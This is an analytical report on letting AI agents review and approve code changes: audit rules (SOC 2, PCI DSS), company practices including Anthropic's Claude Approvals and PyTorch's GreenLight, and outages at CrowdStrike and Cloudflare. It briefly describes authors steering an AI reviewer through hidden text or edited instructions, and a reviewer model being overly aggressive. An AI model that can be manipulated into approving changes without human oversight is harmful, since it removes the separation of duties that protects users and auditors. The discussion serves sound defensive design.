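Many business customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines the supplier's controls over security and related matters. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. Criterion CC8.1 in its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve software changes, among other steps, to meet its objectives, but doesn't mention a human reviewer. The AICPA also lists "points of focus" to help apply each criterion, such as having a process to approve changes before implementing them, but a company need not show that it meets every one.

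This supports the view of Vercel's compliance head that a documented process can be enough. But auditors also look for separation of duties, meaning that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. Kosli's *Deployment Approvals* defines it for software as approval by someone else who understands the change and accepts its risk. This is meant to prevent fraud as well as mistakes, since a developer who could approve his own edit to a payroll system could use it to pay himself. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says the AICPA revised its points of focus in 2022 to emphasise that no one should approve or test their own work.

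An AI reviewer can check a change, and perhaps understand it, but it can't accept the risk the way an employee can. If a developer asks one AI agent to write a change, a second approves it, and the developer merges it, only one person has taken part. Whether this separates duties depends on whether the developer can influence the reviewer. A bot with protected instructions might be harder for a dishonest developer to influence than a friendly colleague, but a developer who can edit the bot's instructions, or hide misleading text in a change, could in effect approve their own work.

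At Ona, the agent approves the review but a person always merges, and Stark treats the merge as the approval that auditors can trace. He also writes that authors now merge while the work is fresh in their minds, so the person merging is often the author. In those cases, the merge identifies who is responsible but doesn't add a second human reader. The head of product design and engineering must approve any edit to the agent's criteria or instructions, and any switch to a different AI model.

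Rewind lets its bot review changes that other AI agents write, but requires a person to merge them. North considers it unacceptable for AI to write, review and ship a change with no human checkpoint. Rewind's compliance lead joined the project at the start and helped produce a table matching each control to its evidence, along with an assessment of thirteen ways the system could fail. North rates the risk of all thirteen as low or minimal after safeguards, but doesn't report an auditor's opinion.

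Intercom goes further than Rewind would allow. In the first four weeks of Intercom's wider rollout, Claude wrote 497 changes that the approval system then reviewed and shipped. Intercom still holds the engineer who ships a change accountable, and expects them to watch it in production and be ready to undo it. Before expanding the system, it brought in its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that the process and its records would satisfy SOC 2 and other frameworks. Intercom's account doesn't include Schellman's conclusions.

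All three policies hold one engineer accountable, even though that engineer may not have written the code or read it closely. This does little to prevent faults unless the engineer has the time and knowledge to check the change. Auditors' expectations are also unsettled. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the forum of the compliance software company Vanta, RK asks whether anyone has passed an audit with no human approver, and how to stop Vanta's automated tests from flagging every merge without one as a failure.

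### Whether payment-card rules require a human reviewer

The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is more specific than SOC 2. It requires companies that handle card data to review their custom software before release. But the review may be manual, automated or both, according to WithPCI's *6.2.3 Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released*, which reproduces the current wording.

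Requirement 6.2.3.1, which WithPCI also reproduces, applies only to companies that choose manual review. It requires a review by a knowledgeable person other than the author, then approval by a manager who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review involves at least three people. A company that uses only automated review still needs approval by "authorized parties" for each change to its live systems, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*.

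The standard therefore doesn't require a person to read every change, but that leaves open whether software can be an authorised party. Guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, suggests that it sometimes can't. The council's *AI Principles* advises companies not to let AI give management-level approvals, because AI can't take responsibility, and not to automate the whole path from writing code to releasing it. It also advises making a named person responsible for what an AI system does. The principles aren't requirements, and for security patches they allow anything from one blanket approval to a separate approval for each system.

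Ona's policy fits this advice most easily, because a person merges every change. Rewind's policy does so for AI-written changes. Intercom's 497 autonomous changes would be harder to defend if they affected card data, unless an assessor accepted that having an engineer responsible for each one was enough human involvement. A company could avoid this problem by excluding payment code from automatic approval, as Meta does with code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

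## PyTorch, OpenAI and Anthropic: AI approval in open source and at AI companies

Holding one engineer accountable for a change is harder in an open-source project, where strangers propose many of the changes, than in a company. PyTorch therefore lets an AI reviewer approve only changes from maintainers, the developers who look after parts of the code. OpenAI and Anthropic use their own AI models to check nearly every change their engineers submit. In all three places, an AI agent may also have written the change, so author and reviewer can make the same mistakes. Most of the evidence on how well these systems work comes from the people who built them.

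### GreenLight: automatic approval for maintainers

PyTorch's AI reviewer is called GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes it as an open-source take on RADAR, Meta's system for reviewing and landing low-risk changes. PyTorch's plan, published in May, limited automatic approval to changes by maintainers who could already approve other people's changes to the same files, because, it explained, the system depends on trusting the author. PyTorch said it wanted to speed up changes that were already easy to review without relaxing its standard for landing code.

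This test of authors is stricter than RADAR's, which accepts most engineers at Meta who belong to an on-call rotation. Skipping the second reader should be less risky when the author is qualified to be one. But experts can still overlook their own mistakes, and trusting a maintainer is different from trusting code that the maintainer's AI agent wrote. If people use AI instead of typing code themselves, PyTorch expects them to read every line, and in May it did not accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository. If a maintainer only skims an agent's change and GreenLight approves it, no one has read the change carefully.

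Without GreenLight, an attacker who took over a maintainer's account would have to persuade a second maintainer to approve a malicious change. With GreenLight, the attacker has to get past an AI reviewer instead, and can practice on a private copy because the system is open source. Outsiders can also look for the same weaknesses and report them. Because PyTorch's history is public, they can compare how often the project reverts changes that GreenLight approved and similar changes that people approved. They would need to exclude reverts of changes that broke something inside Meta, since even well-reviewed changes can do that.

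An AI reviewer can also object too often. Edward Yang, a PyTorch developer, wrote on PyTorch's developer blog in October that Claude, Anthropic's model, had been "overly aggressive" as a code reviewer. He wrote guidance for it on faults that predate the change, might never occur in practice, or matter too little to justify an elaborate fix. Such guidance acts as a threshold, but unlike with a numerical score, the team can't easily predict how many more changes will pass after an edit to the wording.

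### OpenAI: a security review that can block

At OpenAI, every engineer's pull request goes through an automated security review that can block the merge without a person stepping in, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), which summarises an article in The New Stack. OpenAI's models also upgrade dependencies (the outside code that a program relies on) and carry out large refactors. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, argues that people should now spend less time reviewing code and more time discussing intent and design before anyone writes it.

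Letting a model block changes is safer than letting it approve them, since a wrong block only wastes an engineer's time. A blocking check therefore makes the code safer as long as people review as carefully as before, but they may not. Four Signals reports that OpenAI's review models have reached "superhuman" benchmark results for correctness and security, and a human reviewer who knows this has less reason to read closely. Moving people's effort to planning has a similar drawback, because agreeing on a good design doesn't show whether the code follows it.

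### How Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews its own changes

Anthropic has described its internal practice in more detail in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), which covers the team that builds its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude writes about 90% of that team's code. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the edit without access to the first agent's conversation. After the author opens the pull request, several agents search it for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate review looks for security problems. Any unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

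The voting should reduce false alarms, but it can't recover a bug that no agent reported.

A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two, though changes to some paths always need a person. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, so most changes would have no independent human reader. The team accepts this partly because it can limit the damage from a faulty change. New code usually starts behind a flag, Anthropic's employees try it first, and the release then spreads gradually. In the rule *p* × *L* × *s* > *C*, these steps lower *L*, the loss if the change is faulty, so fewer changes are worth a review. A company whose faults cause immediate damage, such as a payment processor, couldn't reduce *L* as easily.

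From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, and the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The team also deals with faults by switching off a flag or landing a fix, neither of which counts as a revert. Wang presents the figures as a before-and-after comparison, so better models or smaller changes could account for some of the improvement.

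### Claude Ship: who counts as a reviewer

Anthropic now sells tools for the same process. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (23 November 2026) announced that Claude can review pull requests, fix them, and approve those that a team's policy allows. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes the three agents involved: Code Review finds problems, PR Steward works on failed checks and comments, and Claude Approvals applies the team's policy. PR Steward and Claude Approvals are still in beta.

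The Claude Code team's reviews block a merge until someone resolves the findings. In Anthropic's product, however, the check always ends with a neutral result and never blocks a merge by itself, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. A customer who wants it to block has to add a rule.

With Claude Approvals, a team writes those rules in a file. Each rule covers certain paths and sets how many people must approve a change to them and whether Claude may approve it too. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* gives the example of requiring two people to approve changes to billing code, and one person to approve changes to test data once Code Review passes. Rules can depend on facts, such as the number of edited lines, or on a model's judgment of how risky the change is. If several rules cover a change, the strictest applies. Teams can start in "observe mode", a form of shadow mode.

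The author can count as one of the people a rule requires, so a rule that requires one person doesn't require anyone else to look at the change. If a rule requires nobody, a bot's change can merge without any person seeing it. Anthropic also warns that giving Claude permission to approve changes doesn't start a review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

In *Claude Approvals*, the engineer Mawer (2026) objects to the most permissive starter policy in Anthropic's documentation, which requires no person other than the author once Claude's review passes. He writes that an author could then merge almost any edit to a dependency or to an AI agent's instructions without a colleague looking at it. Claude Approvals always requires a person for a short list of files, including the policy itself, but the list omits CLAUDE.md, which holds a project's instructions to Claude, and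 the .github folder, which holds its automated checks. Anthropic is more careful with the `/ship` command, which opens a pull request and looks after it. Osmani explains that `/ship` won't commit edits to CLAUDE.md or .github by itself.

Mawer also points to Anthropic's warning that text written by a change's author can steer a classifier's answer. He concludes that classifiers should be able to add reviewers but never remove them, so that a classifier's mistake would cause at most an unnecessary review. But this rule would forbid what Vercel does, and a team that followed it could skip review only on the basis of facts such as file paths and the size of the change, which can also mislead. Mawer's rule suits public projects that take changes from strangers, and sensitive paths in any project. It is probably too strict for a company's own engineers editing documentation.

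Competing products treat an AI approval differently when the author later edits the change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says that administrators can let the AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number, and that any new commit cancels that approval. *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers*, a template for the AI coding tool Cursor, lets an agent approve low-risk changes but never high-risk ones. After an update, the agent must reassess the change and withdraw its approval if the risk has gone up. GitHub's rule is safer, because a new edit can introduce a fault without making the change look riskier.

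### When one model writes and reviews a change

A customer can now use Claude to write a change, review it and approve it. With `/ship`, Claude also decides which of the reviewer's findings are valid and fixes those. How much each step adds as a check depends on whether it catches faults that the others miss.

Suppose an AI author's own checks miss 20 of every 100 faults, and an AI reviewer also misses 20% of faults. If the reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with the author's, it misses 20% of the 20 faults that remain, and 4 get through. If it misses exactly the same faults as the author, all 20 get through and the review adds nothing. More generally, if *m* is the share of faults the author misses and *q* is the share *of those* that the reviewer also misses, the share that gets through is

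*m* × *q*

If the reviewer misses half of the faults the author left (*q* = 50%), 10 of the 100 get through, two and a half times as many as if the misses were independent. An ordinary benchmark doesn't measure *q*, because it includes faults the author would have caught. A team that multiplies two published miss rates will overestimate its safety whenever the misses overlap more than they would by chance.

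Overlap can have several causes, and each of the usual remedies addresses only some of them. Suppose an AI agent, rather than a developer, makes the online shop's free-delivery change and forgets that the payment code uses the same comparison. A reviewer with a fresh context, even one using the same model, might search for other uses and find it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex provides such a fresh context by default, running reviews in a separate thread with their own instructions but on the model the developer is already using. If the reviewer finds the payment code but nothing in the codebase mentions that the bank rejects confirmation requests for $50 or less, a fresh context doesn't help. A different company's model probably doesn't either, because it reads the same files. A test that sends a $50 order to the bank's test system would expose the fault, and a colleague who remembers the bank's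 rule might also catch it.

Running the code therefore gives the most independent evidence, as long as the code's author doesn't also decide what the tests check. An agent that misunderstands the delivery rule can build the same mistake into its test, and the faulty code will pass.

Some evidence suggests that mixing models helps AI reviewers catch critical bugs. *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, describes how GitHub replaced the single AI reviewer in Copilot with several independent ones whose findings it merges into one review. On a budget of $3, using a mixture of models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%, which cut the share missed by about an eighth. Because the budget was fixed, the gain probably comes from the variety of models rather than extra effort.

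That is a useful gain, but a third of the critical bugs still got past every reviewer, and the figure is GitHub's own for its own product. GitHub probably measured it on ReviewBench, which Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) describe as a benchmark built on representative GitHub pull requests. If so, the result doesn't separate out changes that one of the reviewing models wrote, where overlap should be greatest.

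Apart from missing faults, a model might also favour code that resembles what it would have written. A team could test for this by planting the same faults in changes by several models, hiding which model wrote each change, and checking whether a reviewer approves more of the faulty changes written by its own model.

### Which AI-written changes reviewers accept

Human reviewers are already more suspicious of AI-written changes than of human-written ones. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 239 people with code review experience rated how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. They rated each of eight types of change twice, once as human-written and once as AI-written. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

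| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactor that claims to keep behavior the same | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The small gaps at the bottom of the table are misleading. For code that runs several tasks at once, 49% of respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one and 6.3% rated it higher, but the gap in the table is small because most had already rated the human-written version below "likely". More experienced reviewers were no more or less suspicious of AI than others.

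Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship because the question about AI-written changes always came second and asked about additional human explanation, which may have prompted people to want one. Respondents also described only what they would do. In practice, many reviewers approve changes without comment, so acceptance rates are probably higher in busy day-to-day work than in the survey. The team had email addresses for nearly 3,900 developers and also advertised on LinkedIn, so the 239 who completed the survey may hold stronger views than most.

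The gap for refactors matters most for triage. Vercel's classifier labels refactors low-risk, yet only a fifth of these reviewers would accept an AI-written one without further explanation. This doesn't prove that AI-written refactors are more dangerous, but the reviewers have good reason to hesitate, because existing tests may not cover the behavior that a faulty refactor changes. If the same model wrote the refactor, rated its risk and reviewed it, it could make the same mistake about the code at each step and approve a faulty change. A team whose agents write most of its code could keep automatic approval for documentation and cleanup, and send refactors to a person unless tests written before the change cover the code involved.

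## CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Amazon: routine changes that caused outages

Automatic approval for cleanup or documentation assumes that a team knows which kinds of change are routine. In 2024 and 2025, the security company CrowdStrike and the internet company Cloudflare released three changes that their procedures treated as less dangerous than ordinary code, and each caused a widespread outage. AI triage is not known to have routed any of these changes. But both companies had in effect set a threshold by requiring a slow, staged release for new software but not for configuration. Nearly all the evidence comes from detailed post-mortems written by the companies at fault.

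### CrowdStrike: a field that nobody had used

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. CrowdStrike tests new code automatically and manually, then releases it to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", which tells the sensor what suspicious behavior to look for, went out from the cloud after an automatic check. CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data, not code, and wanted to send it quickly because attackers change their methods.

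CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new sensor version added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The template still passed a stress test in March, and four updates based on it worked normally in March and April. The sensor never tried to read the 21st field because every test and every early update had a wildcard ("match anything") there.

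At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released an update that required a specific value in the 21st field. The update passed an automatic check, which relied on the definition with 21 fields. Sensors then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, but by then it had crashed millions of Windows machines, The Hacker News (2024) reported. Withdrawing it did little for those machines. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

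CrowdStrike says it released the update because of the March test, its trust in the automatic check, and the success of earlier updates. None of those earlier updates had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about it.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025: a file that grew

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a "feature file" listing the traits it uses. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

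According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage resulted from a change engineers made to the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change let users see details of tables they could already reach indirectly. The query that built the feature file didn't specify which database it wanted, so it started returning duplicate rows. The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200, the limit for Cloudflare's traffic software. The newer version of that software crashed and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked real people.

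Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time, but a bad file from any part went to the whole network. The gradual rollout made the fault harder to find. The query sometimes ran on an updated part and sometimes on an old one, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered, and the engineers suspected an attack. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but they didn't stop the file until 14:24. They then restored an earlier version, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. The only check on the file that Cloudflare describes is the 200-feature limit, which took effect after the file had spread.

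### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025: switching off a test tool

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its engineers were gradually releasing a change that let the firewall inspect more of each request. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the engineers turned the tool off because they didn't need it at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic. To do so, they used a system that updates every server within seconds.

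The engineers followed the standard procedure for disabling a rule, which had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but a years-old bug made it fail when it looked for results from the set of rules that had not run. Errors affected customers who were on the older traffic software and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts led the engineers to declare an incident within three minutes, and they took another 21 minutes to revert the change. The outage lasted 25 minutes.

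### Which triage rules would have sent these changes to a person

The table applies the kinds of rules described in earlier sections to the three changes. Every entry is an inference, since none of the companies has reported running such rules on these changes.

| Rule | CrowdStrike's update | Cloudflare's permission change | Cloudflare's switched-off tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive file paths | Person only if the list includes detection data | Person | Person only if the list includes network-wide settings |
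| Size | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Category of change | Person if it counts as security, approved if it counts as configuration | Person | Probably approved, as an internal test tool |
| Score learned from past incidents | Approved | Unclear | Approved |
| Language model looking for bugs in the edit | Approved | Probably approved | Approved |

Triage by size does worst at flagging these three changes, because all of them were probably tiny. A learned risk score does little better, since updates like CrowdStrike's had a clean record and so did Cloudflare's procedure for disabling rules. Lists of risky paths and categories do best, but only if whoever wrote them had already realised that data and settings can be as dangerous as code, and CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had decided they were less dangerous.

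A human reader probably wouldn't have seen the fault in any of the three changes, because each edit was reasonable by itself and exposed an old mistake somewhere else. CrowdStrike's reviewer would have seen 21 fields in both the update and the definition, and would have had to count the inputs in sensor code written months earlier to find that there were only 20. The reviewer of the permission change would have needed to know about a query in the bot-detection system. The reviewer of the December change would have needed to know what an old piece of code did after skipping a type of rule that nobody had skipped before. An AI agent that searched the whole codebase might have had a better chance of finding these faults, especially the mismatch between 20 inputs and 21 fields.

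A person who missed the bug could still have helped by asking why the change had to reach every machine at once. This suggests another triage rule, based on how many machines a change reaches before anyone can see its effects. The rule would have flagged CrowdStrike's update and the December change. It would have missed the November permission change, which was gradual, unless somebody had applied it to the feature file. The system rebuilt that file nearly 300 times a day, too often for a person to review, so only automatic checks could have protected it.

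### Limiting the damage

In the rule *p* × *L* × *s* > *C*, these changes had a very large loss, *L*, and a near-zero *s*, the chance that a reviewer catches the fault. For example, a configuration change with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 million outage has an expected loss of $1,000. If a reviewer would catch 1% of such faults, a $50 review saves only $10 on average. If the company instead releases the change to 1% of its machines and stops when those fail, the outage costs about $100,000 and the expected loss falls to $10, a saving of $990.

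Cloudflare already released its software this way. According to *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan Cloudflare published after the two outages, each team chooses the stages of a release, the measurements that show whether it is working, and what to do if it fails. New software goes first to Cloudflare's employees, then to a growing share of customers, beginning with those on free plans. If a measurement shows a problem at any stage, the system automatically restores the previous version. Since the outages, Cloudflare has extended this process to most of its configuration changes, and CrowdStrike has introduced stages for its detection updates.

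Automatic rollback undoes the latest step whenever errors rise, without waiting for people to find the cause. In November, nearly three hours passed between the first automated detection and engineers stopping the feature file, mostly because they didn't know what was wrong. Automatic rollback requires each step to be a recorded release with a previous version to restore, and the feature file wasn't released that way.

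Switching off a feature flag is faster still, but it is also a change. After the November outage, Cloudflare planned to add more global kill switches, and in December a kill switch caused the errors. Before an emergency, a team should test its switches on every kind of rule or feature it might have to turn off.

Staged release works best against faults that appear quickly, as all three of these did. It would do little against the deleted discount calculator described earlier, because the billing job that needs it runs only at the end of the month. The first stage must also resemble the rest of the network. The December fault affected only customers with a particular combination of old software and firewall rules, so a first stage of only customers on the new software would not have exposed the fault.

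Catching rare faults requires a large first stage. By the rule of three, a company needs about 30,000 machines in that stage to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one machine in 10,000. Staging also delays protection against attacks, and the fast path existed to avoid that delay. For these three changes, though, a pause of a few minutes at 1% of machines would probably have been enough to catch the faults.

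### Changes that a revert cannot undo

On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare had another outage, this time from an ordinary code change. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to the rest of the internet that it handles traffic for them. Staff used to remove blocks by hand when customers asked. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how engineers automated this with a task that requested the blocks awaiting deletion from a database. The request included the filter for those blocks but left its value empty, so the database returned every block and the task began deleting them all.

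The task processed the blocks one at a time, so engineers were able to stop it 50 minutes later, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306. Some customers could restore their own service from a control panel, but for others the task had also removed the settings that linked their addresses to Cloudflare's products. Engineers needed more than four further hours to rebuild those settings.

This change had passed code review and tests, which concentrated on the steps a customer would follow and not on what the task would do when it ran by itself. The team merged it on 5 February, two weeks before the faulty request ran. Unlike the faults in the three earlier outages, this one was visible in a few lines of code, and a reviewer might have found it by asking what the task would delete if the filter failed.

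Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) calls cleanup inherently dangerous, while the review agent in Meta's RADAR treats removing dead code as a safe pattern, but deleting code is easier to undo than deleting data. Reverting a change brings back a function it deleted, but not customer records it deleted. A leaked password is worse, because a single copy is enough to do harm. The password stays in the codebase's history after a revert, and staged release doesn't help, so the team has to replace the password and find out whether anyone has used it.

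Such changes need a stricter threshold. Rearranged, the rule is that a review is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C* / (*L* × *s*). If a review costs $50 and catches 30% of defects, and rollback limits the damage from a fault to $20,000, *p* must exceed 0.8%. If the fault would permanently destroy data worth $2 million, the threshold falls to 0.008%, or one chance in 12,000. Few models can estimate such small risks, so it is simpler to send every change that can delete data or expose secrets to a person.

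A team can also make the deletion reversible, for example by hiding records for a month before erasing them. Tuber and Trumic describe plans to save snapshots of the address data and to automatically halt any process that withdraws addresses too fast or too broadly.

### Cloudflare's tiered AI reviewer

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a triage system that the company built as part of its recovery programme. The system sorts each merge request into one of three tiers, which determine how many AI agents review it but not whether a person does. Cloudflare writes that the system isn't yet a replacement for human review.

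| Tier | Which changes | AI agents | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 edited lines in up to 20 files | 2 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 edited lines in up to 20 files | 4 | $0.67 |
| Full | All others, and any change to a security-related path | 7 or more | $1.68 |

In the full tier, separate agents look for problems such as security holes, slow code and breaches of company rules. A coordinating agent removes duplicates and false alarms, then approves changes with at most isolated warnings and blocks those with a critical problem. An engineer can override it by commenting "break glass", which happened on 0.6% of 48,095 merge requests in the first month. That figure, which Cloudflare is proud of, would also be low if the system rarely blocked anything, and Cloudflare deliberately designed the system to favour approval.

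Size is a poor guide here for the same reason as in the table of triage rules. If Cloudflare's engineers had submitted the December change as a merge request, it would probably have counted as trivial, unless its path sounded security-related, and would have received the fewest agents and a cheaper coordinating model. Sending every trivial and lite change through the full review would have cost at most about $64,000 more that month, which seems small next to the cost of a network-wide outage. But the extra agents might not have helped. Cloudflare acknowledges that its reviewers struggle to judge how a change affects other systems, and the permission change caused an outage by affecting another system.

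The agents also enforce the Codex, a set of engineering rules that Cloudflare wrote down after the outages. Cloudflare argues that enforcing these rules earlier would have blocked the merge requests that caused the November and December outages. One rule bans the Rust shortcut that made the newer traffic software crash on an oversized file. An AI reviewer could well have caught that shortcut when someone first wrote it.

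The claim is weaker for December, because the faulty code was many years old and the reviewer reads new changes. The rule also wouldn't have stopped anyone from making the permission change, and the older software gave wrong scores in November even though it didn't crash. Snapstone, the other half of the programme, releases configuration in stages and rolls it back automatically. It would have limited both outages without anyone having to foresee the bug.

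Reimann, in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, reports that the AI reviewer flagged about 230,000 breaches of the Codex's rules and withheld approval for almost 16,000 of them. He doesn't estimate how many would have caused harm, so these later figures don't show how much the Codex helps.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal meeting's briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer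 to sign off their AI-assisted changes. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

Amazon rejects much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code, and it introduced no new approval requirement for engineers who use AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the scale of the damage to its own systems, which let one person's error spread further than it should have.

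The two accounts of AI's role are partly compatible, since a change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted but not AI-written. But they differ on how many incidents AI contributed to, and Amazon hasn't published post-mortems as detailed as Cloudflare's for outsiders to check them against. They also directly contradict each other on the sign-off rule. Internal documents reported by several outlets describe a different measure, a 90-day programme of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical retail systems, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Amazon could have added those checks without singling out engineers who use AI.

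If the sign-off rule did exist, it would triage changes by who wrote them and with what tools. It might have prevented the wiki incident, because a senior engineer is more likely to know that a page is out of date. But it would depend on engineers reporting that they had taken an AI tool's advice, since the code wouldn't show it. Extra checks on the 335 critical systems wouldn't depend on such reports, and they would apply where a mistake does the most damage, whoever made it.

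## Pretrial release and code triage: learning from outcomes that earlier decisions shaped

A company that triages its changes will eventually want to retrain its risk score or rewrite its rules using the outcomes of past changes. But earlier triage affected both those outcomes and what people recorded about them. This problem got its current name from research on American courts, where it takes a simpler form than in software.

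After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If a released defendant fails to appear in court, the court records it. A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have appeared if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this difficulty, in which the labels a model would train on exist only for people whom judges chose to release.

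The missing outcomes of jailed defendants would do little harm if judges released people at random, but judges notice things that the data leave out. Suppose a judge jails most defendants with long criminal records but releases those whose relatives vouch for them in court, and nearly all of those released turn up for trial. The relatives aren't recorded, so a model trained on the data learns that people with long records are reliable and recommends releasing the rest too. Testing the model on past cases wouldn't expose the mistake, because only released defendants have outcomes to test against. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors makes both the predictions and their evaluations misleading.

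### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues test a model despite the missing outcomes by using the fact that some judges release more people than others. Their method, contraction, works if the court assigns defendants to judges roughly at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 fail to appear. Researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and let the model choose 100 more to jail. They know which of the 900 failed to appear, so they can count the failures among the remaining 800. If 45 of the 100 failed to appear, 105 failures remain, which is 15 fewer than the strict judge had at the same release rate.

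This method doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. But it can't test a release rate above the most lenient judge's, and its result is noisy if that judge handled few cases.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk of failing to appear, which makes their decisions easier to compare with a prediction. The team trained a model on released defendants and simulated its use on others. The simulated policy could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures. Judges had released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear.

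The simulation assumed that jailed defendants, if released by the model, would behave like released defendants with similar records. The comparison between judges avoided that assumption and also favoured the model. Stricter judges jailed additional people from the whole range of predicted risk instead of choosing those with the highest predicted risk.

The judges might still have had other aims, or information missing from the data. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) re-examined the New York data using a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that allows for both. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This claim is more modest than a 24.7% improvement, but it rests on weaker assumptions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations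 and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance.

### Where the match with code breaks down

Review differs from jail because a reviewed change usually lands anyway. A company can therefore see production incidents from every landed change, whether or not anyone read it. Triage distorts the records in two other ways, with opposite effects.

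Records of defects found in review cover only the changes that someone reviewed. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Doctors know for certain whether a patient has a disease only if they order the definitive test, and they order it for patients who already look ill. Accuracy figures based on those patients can be wrong for everyone else.

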